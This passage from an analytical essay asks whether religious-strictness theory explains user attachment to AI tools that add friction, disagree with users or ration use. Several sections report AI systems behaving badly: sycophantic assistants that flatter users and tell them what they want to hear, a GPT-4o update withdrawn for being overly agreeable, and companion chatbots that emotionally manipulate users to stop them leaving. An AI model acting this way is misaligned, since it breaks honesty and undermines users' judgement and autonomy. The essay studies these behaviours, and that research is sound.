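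In a summary for The Christian Century, Hout, Greeley and Wilde attribute 70 percent of the liberal denominations' decline relative to conservative ones to this difference in family size, and the other 30 percent to a steep fall in the number of conservatives who converted to liberal denominations. That fall could mean that strict churches became better at keeping their members, though people may have stopped switching for other reasons. Ferguson also cites a 2010 study by Thomas and Olson in which strictness still predicted a congregation's growth after they accounted for fertility.

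However, Iannaccone was mainly trying to explain why members of strict churches contribute so much, rather than why those churches grow, and a small church can have very devoted members. The birth-rate argument therefore weakens the claim that strictness attracts people, but does less damage to the claim that it keeps free riders out.

Kelley thought that the stricter a group was, the stronger it would be. Iannaccone disagreed, writing that strictness has diminishing returns and that the optimal level depends on the members. Beyond that level, people find the demands excessive, and the group may lose committed members as well as free riders.

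Ferguson tested this idea with survey data from over 9,000 Protestant congregations. Conservative congregations that strongly emphasised abstaining from alcohol had 73 percent higher odds of growing than other conservative congregations. The difference was 55 percent for moderate denominations and not significant for liberal ones. In a separate survey, most liberal Protestants had no objection to drinking. Ferguson concludes that a prohibition helps only if it suits the people a church might attract.

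The result for liberal congregations is less certain than it looks, because only 69 of them emphasised abstinence from alcohol. Their odds of growing were 36 percent higher than those of the other liberal congregations, but with so few cases, even a real effect of that size could fail to reach significance. The explanation is still plausible, and for AI tools it would mean that the same friction could please people preparing for an exam and drive away people booking a hotel.

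Sacrifices may also strengthen a group by persuading onlookers. Joseph Henrich explains costly displays through cultural learning. People can't see what others believe, so they pay attention to acts that would make little sense for a nonbeliever. A preacher who gives away his savings is more convincing than one who only recommends it. In Henrich's account, the display changes what onlookers believe, whereas in a signalling account it mainly reveals what the person making it already believed.

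### Why the analogy mostly fails for AI tools

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Debate*, objects that Iannaccone has a theory of group membership rather than of religion, since almost everything in it applies equally to fraternities, chess clubs and football teams. Iannaccone himself applied the model to fraternities, political parties, work groups and families. So it is reasonable to ask whether it also applies to people who use the same software, although most of them don't belong to a group through it, and there are other differences too.

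Church demands make other activities less attractive, while friction makes the tool itself less attractive. In the laboratory game, a sacrifice of 0.40 reduced the return on tokens that players kept. Friction would be more like a cut in the return on tokens they gave, say from 0.40 to 0.20, while a kept token still earned 1.00. The net cost of giving would then rise from 0.60 to 0.80, and players would have more reason to keep their tokens. People should therefore switch to alternatives and use a demanding tool less.

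Suppose an essay takes a student 90 minutes alone, 40 minutes with an easy assistant and 60 minutes with one that requires a draft. The extra 20 minutes may lead the student to write short pieces unaided, as the designer hoped, or to use the easy assistant for everything. Recorded use of the demanding assistant would fall by the same amount in both cases, so its designer couldn't tell from the records whether the student was thinking more or just using something else.

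The evidence on use is consistent with this. When Collins and colleagues required a second click, people asked for help less often. People sent more messages to the guided mathematics tutor and the single-sentence assistant, but each reply contained less, and nobody in those studies could switch to a competing tool.

A policy that resembled a church's demands would make the alternatives harder to use. For example, a university might block every assistant except the one it had licensed. Students would then use the licensed assistant more, because they would substitute it for the blocked ones. They wouldn't necessarily like it better, and the policy would have nothing to do with helping them think.

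AI companies also want something different from their users than strict churches want from their members. In Carvalho's model, religious groups can benefit from their members' time or their money. When members earn low wages, the group needs their time, so it imposes rules that keep them away from outside activities. When they earn high wages, it relaxes the rules so that they can mix with other people, earn more and donate. A company that earns its money from subscriptions is closer to the second case and gains little from its customers' sacrifices.

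A second difference is that most AI use produces no club good. Half-hearted singing makes a church service worse for other worshippers, but one person's careless questions to an AI assistant don't worsen the answers others get. Driving casual users away therefore does nothing for those who remain. Heavy demand can slow a service down, but then the company would want to discourage its heaviest users, who are often its most enthusiastic.

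Even without a club good, friction can screen out casual users, and that alone can make a tool's users look more attached. Suppose an assistant has 100 users whose attachment is surveyed on a scale from 0 to 10. Sixty casual users score 2 each and 40 keen users score 6 each, for an average of 3.6. The company then requires users to write a draft, and 50 of the casual users leave. The remaining 10 casual and 40 keen users average 5.2. Average attachment has risen by almost half, though no individual user has become more attached.

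Screening can even hide a fall in attachment among the users who stay. If the new requirement annoyed each of them enough to lower their score by one point, the average in the company's survey would be 4.2, still higher than before.

This can happen even if friction bothers keen users as much as anyone else. They only need to get more from the tool, which gives them more reason to put up with the friction, as in Carvalho's example of the minority group. The people who leave may also be the ones who like thinking least, so the same process could make friction appear to improve users' thinking. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who enjoyed mental effort benefited more from being made to think, which gives some reason to expect this.

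To avoid being misled, researchers would have to assign friction at random and keep surveying everyone, including people who stop using the tool. In the example, the average across all 100 original users would still be 3.6 if nobody's feelings had changed. Aimone and colleagues needed randomly assigned groups for a similar reason. Without them, the generosity of people who had chosen a high sacrifice would have looked like an effect of the sacrifice.

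### Where a group could form around a tool

The analogy is stronger when users depend on one another. People who use the same assistant may swap prompts, test new versions together and answer each other's questions. What they learn is a kind of club good if only members can see it, but on a public forum anyone can read the advice without contributing. Unlike a visitor who eats the free food in Haight-Ashbury, a reader takes nothing from the people who provided it, but many newcomers asking the same basic question may wear out those who answer.

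A difficult tool might protect such a group. Suppose 200 people share methods for an assistant that takes weeks to learn, and nearly all who learn it go on to help others. An easier version might bring in 5,000 people who only ask for help. The experienced members could reasonably prefer the difficult version because its users are more likely to help each other. Iannaccone's model would fit this case quite well.

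But they would be attached to the group rather than to the assistant. For the newcomers to the Dutch student organisations, too, good company seemed to matter more than hardship. If the whole group moved to another assistant, most members might go with it and miss nothing about the old one. Researchers could test this by offering a better tool to individual members of some groups and to other groups as a whole. If people tended to refuse when invited alone but accept when everyone moved together, they would be loyal to the group.

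Mastering a difficult tool can also bring status. This comes closer to a true costly signal than a compulsory draft does, because learning is easier for people with talent or real interest and other people can see the results. Programmers argued at length over hard-to-learn text editors well before AI assistants existed, and some clearly enjoy being known as experts in one. Henrich's account suggests that a respected engineer who spends months learning a tool may also convince colleagues that it is worth having.

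Status could lead to the identity-driven loyalty that premise 4 describes. If an expert's reputation depends on knowing how to use a difficult assistant, an easier and better rival threatens that reputation. The expert may then defend the old tool because using it marks them as an expert, and a fair comparison of the two might not change their mind.

But most well-meant friction wouldn't have this result. Difficulty confers status only if some people overcome it better than others. A 30-second wait is the same for skilled users and beginners, and holding down four keys doesn't earn admiration. An assistant that asks hard questions about an argument might confer status, if users could show others how well they had answered. Even then, they would be showing that they can argue, which they could show just as well with another tool.

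Stigma may resemble a church's demands more closely than any design feature does. Someone whose friends mock them for talking to an AI companion may enjoy those friends' company less and spend more time with the companion, or with other people who have one. The mockery makes alternatives to the companion less attractive, as religious dress can for alternatives to a church, and it drives away less committed users. But it comes from outsiders, so a designer can't take credit for it or easily remove it.

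It also works only if other people know. Carvalho's examples of religious markers are conspicuous. A headscarf, for instance, leads others to expect strict behaviour from the woman who wears it. Most people can use AI unnoticed, and those who hide it avoid the stigma but can't easily find others in the same position. Rules that require authors to disclose AI use could change this. But the Burmese-speaking student who disclosed using ChatGPT was defending access to academic publishing rather than ChatGPT, which suggests stigma may unite people around a cause more readily than around a product.

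There is very little direct evidence on these communities. The Reddit posts that De Freitas and his colleagues analysed show that people gather to discuss particular chatbots and that some mourn together when a company changes one. The posts don't show whether taking part in the forum deepened anyone's attachment or whether the most attached users were more likely to join. The study also didn't test whether a tool's difficulty brought its users together.

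The clearest sign of identity forming around friction comes from people who avoid AI. Some now practise "friction-maxxing", deliberately choosing slower or less convenient ways of doing things, which can include writing or researching without AI. This fits Iannaccone's model better than a demanding assistant does. Participants give up a convenience that outsiders enjoy, the sacrifice is easiest for people who like doing the work themselves, and participants can tell others about it. Any resulting loyalty is likely to be to working unaided, or to other people who do the same.

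## Assistants that disagree with their users

An assistant can also add friction by disagreeing, which requires no extra clicks or typing from the user. When a student asks whether cities should charge for parking, the assistant answers at once but says the student's favourite argument is weak. This mostly hurts the student's pride. They can't get past the disagreement by typing nonsense, but they can tell the assistant to stop arguing or switch to a more agreeable one.

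The idea of deliberately building assistants that disagree with their users goes back at least to a 2024 proposal for "antagonistic AI". Disagreement is harsher than the questions-only design that Chen and Gero tested, because the assistant takes a position. It could drive people towards tools that agree with them. It could also make them value the assistant's approval more, because they don't always get it.

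### What praise is worth

Praise is informative to a writer only if worse work would have been less likely to get it. Suppose a student thinks an essay is equally likely to be good or bad, and a frank assistant praises 90 percent of good essays and 20 percent of bad ones. Out of 100 good and 100 bad essays, it would praise 110, of which 90 are good. Its praise therefore raises the chance that the student's essay is good from 50 to 82 percent.

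A flattering assistant praises 95 percent of good essays and 90 percent of bad ones. Of the same 200 essays, it praises 95 good ones and 90 bad ones, so its praise raises the chance that an essay is good only from 50 to 51 percent. The size of that increase depends on the ratio between the two rates. The frank assistant is four and a half times as likely to praise a good essay as a bad one, while the flattering assistant is almost equally likely to praise either.

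An assistant could also object at random, praising 70 percent of essays whatever their quality. It would seem independent because it criticises the other 30 percent, but its praise would leave the chance that an essay is good unchanged at 50 percent.

| Assistant | Praises good essays | Praises bad essays | Chance the essay is good after praise | Chance after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
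| Flattering | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Random | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

A student who knew these rates would have good reason to prefer the frank assistant, so that preference would reflect earned trust rather than the unwarranted loyalty in premise 4.

But students see not these rates but how often an assistant objects, and by that measure the random assistant looks far more independent than the flatterer. To tell the random assistant from the frank one, they need to know which essays were good, for instance from a teacher's marks. Without such feedback, people may not notice the difference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people followed a helpful assistant far more than an unhelpful one when they had feedback, but not when they only talked with it.

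Real assistants are not fully frank with their users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model. One had its default behaviour, one was told to be objective, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, which meant agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of honest judgement. One test used 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing the same quarrel from opposite sides. If a version cleared both narrators of blame, neither could learn anything from its verdict. The default version did this in 25 percent of pairs, the objective version in 19 percent and the strongly sycophantic version in 63 percent.

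In another test, the models gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without the user saying they really liked the piece. A second AI model judged which feedback was more positive. Leaving out ties, the default version was more positive after the remark in 95 percent of comparisons. The objective version was more positive in 65 percent, where 50 percent would mean the remark made no difference. Instructions can therefore make an assistant's praise more informative, but even the objective version partly told people what they wanted to hear.

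### Critics who come round

People may also like a critic's praise for reasons unrelated to information. Elliot Aronson, who had run the embarrassment-test experiment with Mills, studied this with Linder in 1965. According to *Top 5 Classic Studies in the Psychology of Attraction*, college students attended a series of meetings and, apparently by accident, overheard someone describing them. The remarks were positive throughout, negative throughout, negative and then positive, or positive and then negative.

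Students liked the speaker who praised them throughout, but they preferred the one who began with criticism and ended with praise. This finding became the basis of gain-loss theory. According to the reference entry *gain-loss theory of interpersonal attraction*, changes in how rewarding someone is affect us more than a constant level of liking or disliking. The theory therefore predicts that we will like someone most when they shift from criticizing us to praising us, and least when they shift from praise to criticism.

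A student might like a converted critic because the earlier criticism showed good judgement. This explanation fits the praise calculation, but relief after criticism or the satisfaction of winning someone over could have the same effect. The speaker was secretly working with the researchers and followed a fixed pattern, so the praise carried no real information about the student, but it still made the student like the speaker more.

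A designer could copy that pattern by making an assistant stern for the first week and warm from the third, regardless of how good the user's work was. If gain-loss theory is right, users would grow fonder of the assistant, but they would learn nothing about their work from its change in tone. A frank assistant would produce the same sequence only for someone whose work improved. For everyone else, its praise and criticism would alternate from one piece of work to the next.

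Later research makes the effect look less dependable. *Interpersonal Attraction in Relation to the Loss-Gain Hypothesis* (1996) found that people were more attracted to someone who made a bad impression and then a good one than to someone who did the opposite, but they were most attracted to someone who made a good impression throughout. This reverses the earlier result that matters most here, that people like a critic who comes to admire them more than someone who admired them all along.

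Whether criticism matches a person's own view also seems to matter. In a 1969 experiment, *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations*, people described their own good and bad qualities and then received evaluations from others. They preferred favourable evaluators, and unfavourable remarks provoked more hostility when they didn't match how people saw themselves. An assistant that objects at random would often criticise things the user has good reason to think are fine, so it should annoy people more than a frank one that objects equally often, at least when users are good judges of their own work.

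Students in these laboratory experiments stay for the later meetings, but someone who dislikes an AI assistant's first three replies can close the window before the praise begins.

### Agreement is more popular at first

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the narrator wrong. They then read an AI response that sided with either the narrator or the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a model that either supported or condemned what they had done.

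In both experiments, people who got the sycophantic responses said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality, and trusted its competence 6 to 8 percent more and its morality 6 to 9 percent more. Their judgement arguably suffered, since they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. That willingness was 28 percent lower in the imagined quarrels and 10 percent lower in the real ones.

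These results concern people's judgement and whether they said they intended to return. Nobody checked whether they did, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether anyone would have minded losing the model.

In the live experiment, the researchers told the non-flattering model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever those actions were. Its criticism was therefore as uninformative as the flattering model's praise, and the 13 percent difference is between constant support and constant condemnation rather than between flattery and frankness. The imagined quarrels provide a fairer comparison, because there the critical response followed the forum's verdict. The difference was just as large, though people have less at stake in a stranger's quarrel.

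Participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Someone who sincerely wants a frank assistant may therefore believe they already have one.

Naveed and Fain's experiment is closer to a test of frankness. They instructed their objective assistant to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful, and it was much harder to talk out of a correct answer. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the default version and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic version.

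Two hundred people then each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. It also scored lower on respect than any other version, despite its instructions. Yet people sent it about as many messages, 3.57 per discussion compared with 3.38 for the default, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disagreement made people rate the assistant lower but did not measurably reduce how much they used it, at least among paid participants in a single session.

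Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already agreeable enough to satisfy most people. If so, a company could make its assistant somewhat less sycophantic than the extreme version without losing approval, but might lose some approval if it went all the way to the objective version.

In a separate study, 198 people drafted emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, so the objective version was less popular without clearly improving people's work. The task was to complain about the wrong headphones or a noisy neighbour, which may have been too easy for better criticism to make a difference.

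Naveed and Fain could not separate disagreement from tone, because the objective assistant was probably also less warm. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with an assistant for about six minutes. The assistant either found out the person's opinion and argued for it or kept presenting both sides. In each case, its tone was either complimentary or neutral.

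When the assistant paid compliments, people found it less authentic if it also agreed with them (3.55 out of 7) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). Without compliments, they found it more authentic if it agreed (4.09) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). People who found the assistant more authentic also tended to trust it more and have a stronger intention to keep using it. People apparently recognise flattery when the assistant compliments them, but mistake it for honesty when the assistant only agrees with them. A company could therefore increase trust in its assistant, without making it more trustworthy, by removing the compliments and keeping the agreement.

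The effect was small. In a check on the design, people rated the complimentary assistant only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81). The balanced assistant never opposed anyone outright, so the experiment compares agreement with even-handedness rather than with criticism.

Sun and Wang's score for emotional trust included a question close to attachment as defined here, which asked whether people would feel a personal loss if they could no longer use the assistant. People felt less irritated and resistant when the assistant agreed with them, and Sun and Wang conclude that this raised all three kinds of trust they measured. But the estimated effect on emotional trust was practically zero. Avoiding irritation may make people more willing to use an assistant without making them fonder of it.

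An assistant can also lose users' trust because its disagreement makes no sense. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), one chatbot had instructions to always oppose the user. When people changed their minds during the discussion, it switched sides to keep opposing them, and they trusted it less because the switch showed that its objections depended on their opinion rather than on the question.

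*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that people trusted AI less after a chatbot from their own political side disagreed with them than after one from their own side agreed. Trust was also lower after a chatbot from the opposing side agreed with them. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that people dislike surprises from a chatbot as well as disagreement.

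An assistant can sway people even when it argues against them. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts. Most people who had approved the budget changed their minds, whether the assistant was neutral or opened with praise and added emojis. The study measured decisions, not affection for the assistant. There was no correct answer, so it can't show whether people relied on the assistant too much. It does show that an assistant can influence people without flattering them.

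### Three weeks of being challenged

A single conversation may be too short for users to get used to an assistant that disagrees with them. Students often find that a demanding way of studying takes less effort once they are used to it, and the same might be true of such an assistant.

The best test so far is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters. The topics involved choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do some harm. The challenging assistant questioned people's views and offered counterarguments, in the same general tone as the others.

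People did not seem to grow to like the challenging assistant. Throughout the three weeks, those with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging one. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the feeling of being understood grew slightly with the sycophantic and neutral assistants, and faster with the sycophantic one, but they report no such growth with the challenging one. Other ratings, such as how good people felt afterwards, stayed level or fell slightly.

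People who used the sycophantic assistant also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice over asking the AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, than people who used the neutral one. They were a little less satisfied with their real social interactions, though they spent no less time with others. These results are the closest that any of the disagreement experiments come to evidence about a bond with the AI, and they suggest that agreement deepens it.

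These results don't rule out the gain-loss effect, though, because the challenging assistant never moved from criticism to approval. It had instructions to find flaws in people's reasoning and no memory of earlier conversations, so it couldn't notice that someone had taken its advice and praise them for it. An assistant that gave praise when people deserved it might have done better.

The study also does not show whether people would have come back by choice. About 16 percent of those with an assistant did not complete all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between conditions. But the researchers paid participants and added a bonus for finishing, which would keep many people talking to an assistant they disliked.

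People may find a particular use for an assistant that challenges them. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined what people asked sycophantic, balanced and challenging assistants over three weeks. People with the challenging assistant increasingly asked it to evaluate things for them, while those with the sycophantic one appeared to turn to it more to interpret themselves and their relationships. One possible explanation is that people value a judgment more when it comes from a critic. But the overall trends in asking AI subjective personal questions did not differ between the three conditions, so the study offers tentative evidence about what people use a challenging assistant for and little evidence about how much they use it.

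Ibrahim and colleagues also had another 500 people talk briefly with all three assistants, without labels, and pick the one they would most want to continue with. Most (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic assistant. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

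45 percent preferred an assistant that did not flatter them. A company that offered all three versions might find that users of the challenging one were unusually devoted, but those users would have chosen it, like the players who chose a high sacrifice, so their devotion would not show that the challenge caused it.

These preferences give companies a reason to build agreeable assistants. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers train models partly on users' immediate reactions, so if people reward agreement, training will produce more of it, and a company gains little by resisting what brings its customers back. But too much agreement can also hurt a company. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was "overly flattering or agreeable". Sun and Wang recount that the company acknowledged that optimising for short-term satisfaction had led to supportive but disingenuous responses.

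### Loyalty to a frank assistant

Some people prefer frankness and may well become loyal to an assistant known for it. This would mostly be reasonable. A novelist has good reason to stay with a demanding editor whose judgement is good, and a student has the same reason to stay with an assistant whose praise reliably predicts good marks. Some affection for the assistant does little harm if the student would still switch to a clearly better critic.

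Users may keep trusting an assistant's praise after it stops being frank. Suppose a company updates the frank assistant from the earlier example, and it begins to praise essays as freely as the flatterer. A loyal student still takes its praise to mean an 82 percent chance that an essay is good. Of 185 essays that it praises, the student would expect about 151 to be good, but only 95 are. A student who knew that the assistant was a flatterer would not make this mistake. Sun and Wang's results suggest that if the assistant kept its sober tone, the loyal student might not notice the change, and might even find the assistant more authentic than before.

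Loyalty could also be identity-driven. Someone who likes to think they can take criticism may choose a blunt assistant for that reason and look down on people who use gentler ones. The random assistant could satisfy this user just as well as the frank one, since both supply objections to endure, and the user and their friends might not check whether the objections are right.

Researchers could separate earned trust from attachment to an assistant's manner by randomly assigning people to a frank assistant or one that objects at random, but equally often and in the same tone. Half of each group would see independent marks for their work. If people value information, those who see the marks should come to prefer the frank assistant. If those with the random assistant were just as reluctant to give it up, even after seeing that its objections were uninformative, their loyalty would more likely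 come from its air of independence.

Even if an assistant stays frank, students still have good reason to ask others for feedback. The assistant praises one bad essay in five, and it may repeat the mistake if asked again. If a second critic with the same error rates, but independent errors, also praised the student's essay, the chance that it was good would rise from 82 to 95 percent. A student who trusts one assistant enough to stop showing drafts to a teacher or a friend loses that second opinion.

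## Limits, waiting times and scarcity

Under a daily cap, an assistant might answer twenty questions and then stop until the next morning. The student doesn't have to write a draft or respond to objections. Effort justification can explain little here, because the student hasn't worked for the answers or made anything while waiting. (The timed replies that Chen and Gero tested combined waiting with effort, because users had to keep moving a slider.) If rationing makes people fonder of a tool, it probably works in some other way, and psychologists have studied three possibilities.

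People may want something more when it is scarce, perhaps because they take scarcity as a sign of value. Restriction may also provoke what Jack Brehm called reactance, a drive to regain a threatened or lost freedom, which makes the restricted option more attractive. Enjoyment also usually fades during a long pleasant experience, and an interruption may restore it.

| Mechanism | What the limit raises | When the effect should be strongest | After the limit ends |
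|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | How valuable the tool seems | Supply is visibly short, especially because others want it | Value falls back |
| Reactance | Desire for the restricted option | Someone else restricts a freedom people already had | Desire falls back |
| Interruption | Enjoyment of each session | The activity is pleasant but palls | Enjoyment fades again in long sessions |

### Two cookies or ten

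Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975), in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, used chocolate chip cookies to test the effects of scarcity. They analysed ratings from 134 women at the University of North Carolina who thought they were taking part in a consumer survey. Each woman sat in front of a jar of two or ten cookies. In some sessions, a second experimenter swapped the jar for one with more or fewer cookies. He explained either that there had been a mix-up or that people in his own sessions had eaten more, or fewer, than he expected.

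Each woman then ate a cookie, rated how much she would like another from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all), and suggested a price. Lower numbers in the middle column therefore mean the women wanted another cookie more.

| Cookies in the jar | Wish for another (1 = very much) | Suggested price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Ten throughout | 5.55 | 46 cents |
| Two throughout | 4.23 | 51 cents |
| Ten, then two after a mix-up | 3.51 | 57 cents |
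| Ten, then two because others ate more | 2.63 | 66 cents |
| Two, then ten after a mix-up | 6.48 | 46 cents |
| Two, then ten because others ate fewer | 7.00 | 38 cents |

The women wanted another cookie more when there were only two, and even more when they had watched the supply fall from ten to two. Yet their ratings of the taste did not differ significantly between the groups. If caps on an AI tool had the same effect, people would want their next message more but would be no more satisfied with the answers.

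The women also wanted the cookies less when the number rose from two to ten than when there had been ten all along. A company that lifted a cap might therefore lose whatever fondness the cap had produced.

The researchers worried that some women had guessed the purpose and played along, so they repeated four of the six conditions with 66 women and questioned them closely afterwards. Thirteen had guessed, and among the other 53 the pattern was similar but weaker. Those with two cookies throughout suggested a significantly higher price than those with ten, but the difference in how much they wanted another fell short of the usual standard of significance. With all 66 included, the scarcity effect disappeared. Six of the 13 came from a single condition, so excluding the 13 may have made the remaining groups less comparable.

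Other research on scarcity has a mixed record. Collins's *Replicating scarcity* describes a project in which Leif Nelson, Don Moore and their doctoral students repeated 20 studies with analyses planned in advance. FORRT's *Scarcity Polarizes Preferences*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one of the failed replications. In it, people chose about as many different vegetables when vegetables were scarce (2.92) as when they were abundant (2.86). That study was about variety rather than liking, so its failure doesn't refute the cookie result, but it is a reason not to assume that scarcity changes choices in general.

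A cap on an AI tool also differs from the nearly empty jar in the cookie experiment because it limits access rather than quantity. Worchel and colleagues suggested that limited access may have a weaker effect than limited quantity because people don't get the impression that supplies are running out. A student who has used up today's questions knows that the company can generate just as much text tomorrow. A notice attributing the cap to high demand would be closer to the cookie experiment than one presenting it as a way to encourage healthy habits.

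### Banned detergent and interrupted television

The women who watched their cookies disappear may have been showing reactance, since they had lost something they expected to be able to eat. A natural experiment in the early 1970s tested this outside the laboratory, when Miami banned phosphate detergents and Tampa did not. Michael Mazis found that women in Miami rated phosphate detergents as more effective than women in Tampa did.

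The product was the same in both cities, which suggests that the ban had raised people's opinion of it. But Mazis couldn't assign the ban at random, and women in Miami had also had to try the replacements. If those cleaned badly, the women's higher opinion of the old detergent reflected a fair comparison rather than a reaction to lost freedom. The same problem would arise with AI, because a student who hits a cap on one assistant and spends the evening with a worse one may rightly think more highly of the first.

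Reactance can also increase use without increasing affection. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,161 people talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot either let them go or tried to hold them back, for instance by hinting at something they would miss or by writing as if it were physically restraining them. Attempts to hold people back kept them typing after the goodbye, which the researchers traced to anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. People who stay because they are angry use the chatbot for longer but may like it less. However, the chatbot restricted leaving, so the experiment can't show how people react when a company limits their access.

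The best-known research on interruption concerns television. In six studies reported in 2009 by Leif Nelson, Tom Meyvis and Jeff Galak, people expected advertisements to make programmes less enjoyable, but enjoyed the programmes more with the breaks. The quality of the advertisements made no difference, and other kinds of interruption also increased enjoyment. The benefit disappeared among viewers who got used to things less easily, and for programmes that stayed engaging to the end.

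Longer breaks may have a similar effect. In a small experiment published in 2013, Jordi Quoidbach and Elizabeth Dunn had people eat chocolate in two sessions a week apart. Those who gave up chocolate in between savoured it more at the second session than those who ate as much as they could or received no instructions. Both studies measured enjoyment, and neither tested whether people grew loyal to a channel or a brand of chocolate.

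If interruption works the same way with AI, it should matter most for companions and other chatbots that people use for pleasure over long stretches. Someone who asks about tax, then a recipe, then a broken spreadsheet has less repetition to get tired of. When a break makes conversations more enjoyable, a user who thinks better of the chatbot as a result is partly right, which counts against premise 4.

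### When limits reduce use, and when they don't

Trials with phones suggest that limits can reduce use, as their designers intend. In a study of about 2,000 American adults, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let a randomly chosen group set daily limits on their own apps. Over 12 weeks, this lowered use of social media and other tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, although nobody had to set a limit.

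Short delays seem to help too. David Grüning and colleagues studied 280 people who used an app called one sec, which makes them pause before a chosen app opens and lets them cancel. People canceled 36 percent of the time. By the sixth week, they were trying to open those apps 37 percent less often than in the first. If the delay had made the apps more desirable, attempts should have gone up. But these people wanted to cut down, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how much they would have cut down anyway.

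China has tried compulsory limits on a much larger scale. From November 2019, online games had to limit under-18s to an hour and a half of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined seven billion hours of play from one segment of the industry, covering the 11 weeks before the change and the 11 weeks after it.

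The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of accounts that played heavily rose from 0.77 to 0.88 percent, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. They had decided beforehand that only a doubling of the odds of heavy play would matter in practice, but the odds rose by 14 percent. A stricter rule in September 2021 allowed minors one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Heavy play also rose then, from 0.44 to 0.59 percent.

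Heavy play increased by at least as much in places from Russia to Australia during the same weeks in 2019, so something other than the Chinese rule probably caused the rise in China. That rise is therefore weak evidence of reactance.

The data also covered players of all ages, which makes an effect on minors hard to see. If minors held a tenth of the heavy accounts and all of them obeyed the limit, the share of heavy accounts would have fallen only from 0.77 to 0.69 percent, and a general rise in play could easily have offset that. Minors may also have avoided the limit by using a relative's account or a game that didn't comply. Zendle and colleagues looked for a surge in new installations, a possible sign that young players were opening extra accounts, and found a slight fall instead.

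The phone trials and the Chinese study measured how much people used something, not whether they missed it or would have accepted a substitute. A cap could therefore reduce use in all these trials and still leave people more attached, or fail to reduce use and have no effect on attachment.

### Rules for AI tools

Governments have started to require interruptions, mainly for companion chatbots. California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not one that people use only for customer service or work. Companies must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours of continuing conversation.

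New York's law covers adults as well. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (AGORA, 2025) requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours. The notice must make clear that the user is not communicating with a human, but it does not have to suggest a break. The state still presents the notices as a break, listing them under the heading "Interrupt extended use" in the governor's announcement, which is reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

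Assemblymember Alex Bores defended the rule in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), saying that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that the reminder "interrupts that process". This predicts that reminders weaken attachment, whereas the research on interrupted pleasure would suggest that they strengthen it.

California went further in September 2026, when the governor signed the law described in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 1, 2027, companies must limit under-18s to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations by default. They must take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, flattering children excessively or suggesting that they need to return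 often.

The last of these steps responds to something companion apps already do. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that ended each reply with another question. When one user was leaving for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear all about it that night. A break reminder may do little if the conversation it interrupts ends with an invitation to come back.

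SB 1119 also repeals the three-hour reminder for minors. The repeal has no delayed starting date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. The new limits start six months later, and until then California would require neither the reminder nor the limits.

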